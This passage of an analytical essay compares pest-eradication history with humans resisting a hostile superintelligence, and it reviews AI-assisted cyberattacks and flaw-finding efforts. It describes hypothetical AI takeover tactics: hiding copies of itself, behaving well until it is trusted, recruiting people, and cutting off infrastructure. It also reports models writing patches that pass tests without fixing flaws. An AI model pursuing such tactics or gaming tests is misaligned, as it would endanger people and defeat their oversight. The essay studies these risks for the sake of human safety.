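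An animal may survive because no available method can remove it, or because people decide not to use or pay for a method that could. Byrom and Parkes make a similar distinction. Their three critical rules concern whether eradication is possible, while most of their other rules concern whether it is worth the money, public opposition and side effects.

Manufacturers had every reason to make the cockroach bait work, but they could not fix it until researchers discovered that some cockroaches were refusing the glucose in it. Similarly, researchers could not catch the last possum in the Canterbury trial until they added a more open trap.

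In other cases, people had a method but were unwilling or not allowed to use it. When the US Navy tried to shoot the feral goats on San Clemente, an island off California, a group called Give Our Animals Time sued. The navy then had to use only non-lethal methods, which did not work. Some people also want to keep the pests. Australia earned money from exporting feral pig meat, and Bomford and O'Brien report that recreational hunters were thought to have released feral goats so they could hunt them.

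The amount of harm people will accept also changes. During Britain's muskrat eradication, trappers caught about seven other animals for every muskrat, including otters and thousands of water voles. By 1988, researchers thought this much harm would no longer be acceptable. So a campaign that once succeeded might be impossible to repeat, even though the traps would work just as well.

Whether to remove the last few animals often depends on money. Removing each of the last five goats on Raoul Island cost $10,000. Even when eradication would eventually pay for itself, the benefits may come too late to justify the cost. In a hypothetical example from Bomford and O'Brien, eradication costs $16 per hectare a year for ten years and produces a benefit of $8 per hectare a year. If the benefit starts once the animals have gone, it covers the cost by year 30. But economists usually value future money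 less than money today. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, which divides the value of money by 1.1 for each year of delay, the benefits are worth only about 31 per cent of the cost, even if they last forever.

Some failures have both kinds of cause. When people tried to eradicate Pacific rats from the Hawaiian island of Lehua, unexpected rain gave the rats plenty of food, and regulations restricted baiting along the coast. It is hard to know whether the attempt would have succeeded without those restrictions.

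Better methods can also make a previously impossible eradication possible, though expensive. In 1995, Bomford and O'Brien judged that people were highly unlikely to be able to eradicate any widespread pest from a continent with the methods then available. The New Zealand Department of Conservation's *Quantitative decision support for eradication* notes that newer methods have since allowed people to clear pests from larger islands and areas of mainland.

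The survival of coyotes is weaker evidence of a strong defence than it first appears, because people have restricted some of the poisons that could kill them and now mostly try to protect livestock rather than exterminate the species. Cockroaches are better evidence, because the bait stopped working even though it was cheap and few people objected to killing them.

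## What the cases imply for humans facing advanced AI

Several writers have used animals to argue about whether people could resist a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. In this comparison, humans take the place of the possum or the cockroach. The comparison matters only if the AI's goals conflict with people's. The history of pest control can't show how likely such a conflict is, but it can help identify which of the animals' defences people would have if one occurred.

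### Cats, emus and rats

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made a sceptical case in *Superintelligence*, a talk given in Zagreb in October 2016 and published on Cegłowski's website, Idle Words. One example is the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was severely disabled. Hawking might have understood his cat very well, but he couldn't have got it into a carrier if it didn't want to go. An AI would start in a similar position, on a server with no body, and would have to talk people into doing things for it.

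Albert Einstein could have picked the cat up, but he would have been using his muscles, not his intellect, and the cat could have put up a decent fight. In Cegłowski's last example, which involves a group of people rather than one person, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to kill large numbers of emus in the 1930s, but the birds scattered and won.

In January 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, which argues that an AI with an internet connection would not need a body. Such an AI could trade shares, send emails, rent computers and hire people, including someone to put the cat in the carrier. Einstein could get the cat into the carrier without force if he had time to train it with rewards. Trappers do something similar when they feed wild pigs in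 an open trap for two weeks before setting it.

MIRI's more important point was that people are easier to influence than cats. They act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so someone can persuade, hire or blackmail them using only words.

Cegłowski also suggested that an AI far more intelligent than people might be no better at thinking like a human than people are at thinking like a cat. Pest control offers some support for this. The makers of cockroach bait did not foresee that cockroaches would start refusing glucose, and researchers took years to discover why the bait had failed. But cockroaches leave no written record of what they like and fear, whereas people have written a great deal about themselves, and AI companies train their models on much of it.

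MIRI replied to the emu example that "repeated encounters favor the more intelligent and adaptive party". People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. MIRI thought people could probably engineer a disease that would kill every rat, if they weren't worried about the side effects. It made the same argument about mosquitoes in a footnote. Researchers could give males a gene that made them father only sons. The sons would also carry the gene, and eventually there would be too few females to keep the population going.

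The history of rat control partly supports MIRI's view. Repeated encounters led people to slower and stronger poisons, and most attempts to clear rats from islands have succeeded. But repeated encounters also made rats bait-shy and spread resistance to warfarin. Each new encounter helped whichever side had changed more since the last one, which was not always the more intelligent side. On the islands, people often succeeded by giving the rats no second encounter to learn from.

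MIRI's claim about a disease that could kill every rat was a guess. Eight years later, nobody had shown that the gene drive proposed for New Zealand's rats worked even in the laboratory. The mosquito example has held up better, because a different gene drive wiped out mosquito populations in 2018, though these were in cages, which are much easier to clear than a continent.

### What happened to the emus

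After the First World War, the Australian government settled thousands of former soldiers on farms in Western Australia. National Geographic's *The bizarre story of when Australia went to war with emus* describes how a severe drought in 1932 drove about 20,000 emus onto this farmland, where they trampled the crops. On 2 November, soldiers under Major G.P.W. Meredith arrived at Campion with two machine guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition, according to Australian Geographic's *Looking back*.

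Two days later, the soldiers waited for about a thousand emus to come close, but one of the guns jammed and they killed only a handful. Shooting from moving trucks also failed. According to Discover Wildlife's *Australian officials declared war on this giant bird after it destroyed crops*, the army paused the operation after six days, with the number of dead birds in the low hundreds.

The soldiers began again on 13 November and did better, killing about 100 emus a week by early December, before the operation ended on 10 December. According to Forces News, Meredith's final report listed 986 emus killed with 9,860 rounds. That is exactly ten rounds per bird, so someone may have calculated one figure from the other. Meredith also claimed that another 2,500 emus had died of their wounds.

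The government refused farmers' requests for more machine guns in 1934, 1943 and 1948 but allowed bounty hunting, according to Modern Farmer's *We Fought the Emus (and the Emus Won)* (2014). In six months of 1934, bounty hunters killed 57,034 emus, about 58 times as many as the army had killed and, because the army's operation was much shorter, about 12 times as many per week. Scientific American's *The Great Emu War* notes that the government supplied the ammunition.

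The emus outlasted two machine guns used for less than six weeks, which was not the best that people could do. Within two years, people had found a far deadlier method in bounties. In Cegłowski's favour, Discover Wildlife reports that the bounties also had little effect on the emu population. Killing emus was only a way to protect wheat, however, and people now do that mainly with fences, including the 1,200-kilometre State Barrier Fence. Emus still thrive, but people decide which land the birds can use.

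### Would the contest be close?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, think a conflict with a superintelligence would be hopelessly one-sided. The publisher's description of their book, *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025), compares such a conflict to the best human chess players facing modern chess programs. The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* doubted other parts of the book but considered the claim of a one-sided conflict its strongest. The reviewer accepts that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone if it could carry out long-term plans and had no particular preference for humans living happily.

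Chess is in some ways a misleading model of a conflict between humans and a superintelligence, because both players can see the whole board, the rules never change and no move costs money. Trappers in a New Zealand forest were vastly more intelligent than possums but still struggled to catch the last few, while the rats on South Georgia had almost no chance. The difference in intelligence was enormous in both cases, so it can't explain why one contest was much closer. It mattered more whether people could reach every animal with something it would eat or enter. A superintelligence might be better at finding ways to reach everyone, but people who use the chess comparison assume this without showing it.

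AIs might not need to be more intelligent than people to defeat them. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs with human-level abilities could do so if they came to rival humanity in numbers and resources.

Others think an AI would gain more from living alongside people than from attacking them. People protect honeybees because bees pollinate crops, and they ignore most other species. Greater ability would make it easier for an AI to kill people, but also easier to trade with them or avoid them, so ability alone doesn't show which it would choose. The high cost of removing the last few animals supports this view, because an AI that only wanted to stop people interfering might have no reason to hunt down every survivor.

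But animals can also suffer badly when people want something else. Settlers on the American plains and in Tasmania took over land for cattle and sheep, and wolves and thylacines lost much of their prey. An AI that took land or energy for its own purposes could harm people in the same way, even if it gained nothing from their deaths.

Other sceptics doubt that individual intelligence made humans dominant. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, credits the huge stock of tools and knowledge that people have built up together. If everyone had an IQ of 200 tomorrow, their cars would go no faster and their power stations would produce no more energy. Many machines already reach 15 to 40 per cent of the highest efficiency physics allows, so their efficiency could double no more than once or twice. Even a million times as many software developers would soon run short of hardware and energy.

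*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists a similar objection, along with the observation that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't obviously dominate them. This fits the animal cases, in which intelligence predicted poorly which populations survived.

People needed helicopters and poison as well as intelligence to clear South Georgia. But an AI could use the technology people already have, and it might find cooperation easier than people do. MIRI argues that many copies of an AI could work together and quickly share what each one learned. Vinding's point about hardware and energy is stronger, because an AI would need time to build factories and power stations, and people might notice.

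### Numbers, breeding and variety

There are more than eight billion people, spread across every continent, so some would probably survive most kinds of attack. But people replace their losses very slowly. The world's population has never grown much faster than 2 per cent a year, and at that rate it could withstand losing only about 2 per cent a year on top of ordinary deaths. By comparison, coyote populations in simulations survived even when 70 per cent of the animals were killed every year.

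Humans are also far too slow to evolve a defence. In the earlier animal example, three rounds of poisoning raised the resistant share of a population from 0.1 to 50 per cent. Rats could go through three rounds in a year or two. Three human generations take about 75 years, which is still too short for the population to recover between rounds. A population that lost 90 per cent of its members and then grew by 2 per cent a year would need about 116 years to recover. By then, an AI would be unlikely to still be using the same method.

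Genetic variation might let some people survive a disease or poison that killed most others. Mutations in one gene protect some rats and mice from warfarin, for example, and a few people carry rare mutations in the same gene. An AI could counter such resistance by using several methods at once, as experts recommend for controlling cockroaches and mice.

Variety in how people live might protect them better. Some grow their own food, some live on remote islands, and some rarely use a computer. An attack that depended on one kind of software, or on one city's water supply, would miss most of them. As more people come to rely on the same few systems, this protection weakens.

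In most of the animal cases, the less intelligent side at least bred faster. An AI might be both more intelligent than people and quicker to multiply, because, as MIRI notes, it could fill new hardware by copying its code. The supply of chips and electricity would limit how many copies could run, but making a copy would not take the years needed to bear and raise a child.

If a dangerous AI had copied itself onto many computers, people trying to remove it might face the same problem as pest controllers. They would have to delete the copies faster than it made new ones, stop it from coming back and find every one. A few hidden copies could be enough to undo the work, as two rats may have been on Lord Howe Island.

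### Learning from an attack

Many animals had years to adapt to a single method, but an AI that could run many experiments at once might change its methods within hours.

People learn much faster than they evolve, and news of an attack could reach most of the world in a day. But understanding the attack, agreeing on a response and carrying it out would take longer. If the AI changed its method in the meantime, people would be defending against the old one.

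Learning also requires survivors, and a thorough enough first attack could kill or disable people before they knew they had an enemy. An attack might also take effect slowly, as anticoagulant poisons do. For example, an AI could spend months gaining access to important systems without doing anything that looked like an attack.

First attempts are hard to get right. About one in eight completed island eradications failed, even though people had practised the method for decades. An AI might rehearse in simulations, but it couldn't rehearse in the real world without risking detection. A failed attempt would teach people what to avoid, as a weak dose of poison teaches an animal. That gives a cautious AI a reason to wait, and people a reason to investigate small incidents thoroughly.

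Cegłowski argued that people can't even build a secure webcam, so they should not expect to design a perfectly safe superintelligence on the first try. MIRI agreed that nobody should rely on doing so, and recommended giving AI systems limited tasks and designing them to accept correction, so that a mistake would not be fatal.

### Refuges and limits on the attacker

Remote communities could serve as refuges, but the human population would regrow from them far more slowly than most pest populations do. A thousand people, growing by 2 per cent a year, would need about 350 years to become a million, and they would have to stay out of the AI's reach throughout. Wolves survived in Canada partly because the American campaign stopped at the border, and an AI's campaign might have no such limit.

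Limits on the attacker are more promising, at least early on. An AI would depend on power stations, chip factories and the people who run them, so killing those people would endanger its supply of electricity and chips. Other AIs, or the people who controlled them, might also oppose the attacking AI. Laws and opposition from other people also helped coyotes and San Clemente's goats.

However, some of the limits on pest control would not apply to an AI acting against humans. People avoid certain poisons because they could harm pets, wildlife or people themselves, but a computer can't catch a disease or swallow poison. An AI might also hold back because it needed human workers, but that protection would weaken if robots could do their jobs.

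People depend on machines as well. A rat in a Hampshire barn could live on loose grain, but most people in cities need electricity, running water, transport and electronic payments. An AI that controlled enough of these systems could threaten to cut off the supplies, so it would not have to find each person. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that the head of Britain's cyber security agency says such attacks are likely by 2028. The warning shows how exposed these systems already are, though it isn't about a superintelligence.

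### Untested offers

Rats that refuse to eat from an unfamiliar dish may be the most useful example for people. The human equivalent would be to keep a new AI away from important systems until others had tested it. People could still use some AI, just as wild rats still eat some food.

Prebaiting can overcome an animal's caution about new food. In Kenya, workers fed house crows harmless meat for up to two weeks before adding poison. An AI with hostile goals could likewise behave well while people gradually gave it more access. Its good behaviour when it had little power would be weak evidence of what it would do with more, because a patient hostile system could look the same as a safe one. Most helpful AI systems may still be safe, just as most food that a rat finds is safe.

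Rats can be choosy only if they have something else to eat, as the Hampshire rats did. Similarly, a hospital or power company that kept trained staff and some way of working without AI could keep running after switching off a system it distrusted. Keeping these alternatives costs money, and competition discourages it. MIRI similarly argues that AI companies may give up safety if it means lower profits or falling behind a rival.

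Unlike rats, people can also be recruited to work for their adversary. An AI could pay people to rent computers, collect packages or pass on information, and they might not know who had hired them. It could also persuade people that it deserved their help. Language helped people cooperate to control many animals, but an AI could use it to divide them.

### Survival without self-government

Even the most successful pests have not gained control over their lives. People still kill tens of thousands of coyotes a year, and German cockroaches thrive in kitchens only until someone finds a better bait.

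If an AI took control of the economy but left people alive, as emus live beyond a fence, humans would have held out by the standard applied to the animals. Few people would consider that a good outcome for humanity, since people want to govern themselves and care what happens to each person. So the cases bear mainly on the risk of extinction. They offer much less reassurance about losing control, because nearly all the animals that survived trapping and poisoning did so in a world that people still ran.

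### What people can do that animals can't

Humans have large advantages over every animal in these cases, including the ability to foresee a danger and prepare for it before anyone has died. A rat can't suspect that grain will contain poison next week, but people have been arguing about superintelligence for decades without encountering a hostile one.

People can also warn strangers in detail with almost no effort. Seattle's crows came closest to this, since many learned to recognise a dangerous mask without being caught, but crows can't explain to other crows far away how a trap works. A company that catches an AI deceiving its testers could describe the test to every other company that week, if it were willing.

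The biggest difference is that people build AI, whereas possums had no part in designing trappers and couldn't examine their plans. AI developers can test a system before releasing it, look at what happens inside it, retrain it or decide not to build it.

These powers have limits. Developers don't write an AI's goals line by line. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, they have to train it using outward signs, such as whether people approve of its answers. Once it had more power, an AI trained this way might discover that drugging people was an easier way to make them express happiness. Tests run before then might not reveal the problem.

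People also supply AI with electricity and chips, while rats have no control over the supply of poison. People could refuse to supply a dangerous AI, or switch it off. They would have to recognise the danger and agree to act before the AI had copied itself to computers they didn't control, even if it was making money for them. All these advantages are greatest before a conflict begins, whereas bait shyness and inherited resistance became widespread only after people had started killing the animals.

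### Software defences against AI-assisted attacks

Computer security offers a way to test one of these questions now, namely whether people can repair their defences as quickly as AI helps attackers find the weak points. Because the attackers are people using AI tools and the defenders can use AI too, this test can't show how people would fare against a superintelligence with its own goals.

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Many involved programs that let AI carry out the steps of an attack with little human help. Security teams originally developed such programs to test their own organisations' defences. According to the NCSC, the programs work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing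 ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

The NCSC also found reasons for optimism. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks were also "noisy" (easy to detect), although the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier. A noisy attack that fails is like a sublethal dose of a fast-acting poison, because it warns the target and leaves it able to respond.

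Speed is the bigger concern. The NCSC said in July that some attack steps that once took weeks could now take minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't yet reliable enough. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) notes that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do. One likely reason is that a failed attack does the attacker little harm, while a faulty repair could shut down a hospital's computers.

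AI is speeding up repairs as well. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. The article, published on 3 November, also says experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws. The NCSC's tone was more urgent by early December, when it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

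The clearest figures on finding and fixing come from Project Glasswing, which the AI company Anthropic launched in April 2026 to find flaws in important software. Anthropic publishes a record of some of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives these figures for 2 November:

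| Status | Number |
|---|---|
| All possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public record | 7,349 |
| Of those listed: duplicates | 1,654 |
| Of those listed: withdrawn | 419 |
| Of those listed: not yet reported to the software's maintainers | 193 |
| Of those listed: reported but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Of those listed: marked as fixed | 217 |

Excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries, only about 4 per cent of the listed flaws had been marked as fixed. In the eight weeks before 2 November, the total number of findings rose by 11,813 and the number marked as fixed rose by 15, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

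These figures probably exaggerate the problem. VulnCheck is a security company that has repeatedly criticised Glasswing, and Anthropic updates the record only occasionally. VulnCheck itself had traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, more than twice the number marked as fixed. The record also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). An unfixed flaw doesn't always lead to an attack, and VulnCheck knew of only two of the 442 that attackers had exploited.

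Some of the findings may not be real flaws. Of 34 reports from Anthropic, the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19, judged six to be minor flaws, and had not yet decided on nine. People have to check such reports, which takes time. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that the company's staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws.

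A published fix can protect computers that nobody has attacked, much as a warning can protect a crow that has never been caught, but only if the computers' owners install it. The Record reports that the NCSC has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers flaws that have gone unnoticed for years.

AI could eventually do more of the fixing, but early results were poor. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models from earlier in 2026 to repair six serious flaws under various conditions. The models rarely produced a complete repair that left the rest of the program working. They often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or wrote code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Newer models may do better, but the researchers concluded at the time that AI repairs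 needed supervision from engineers who knew the software well.
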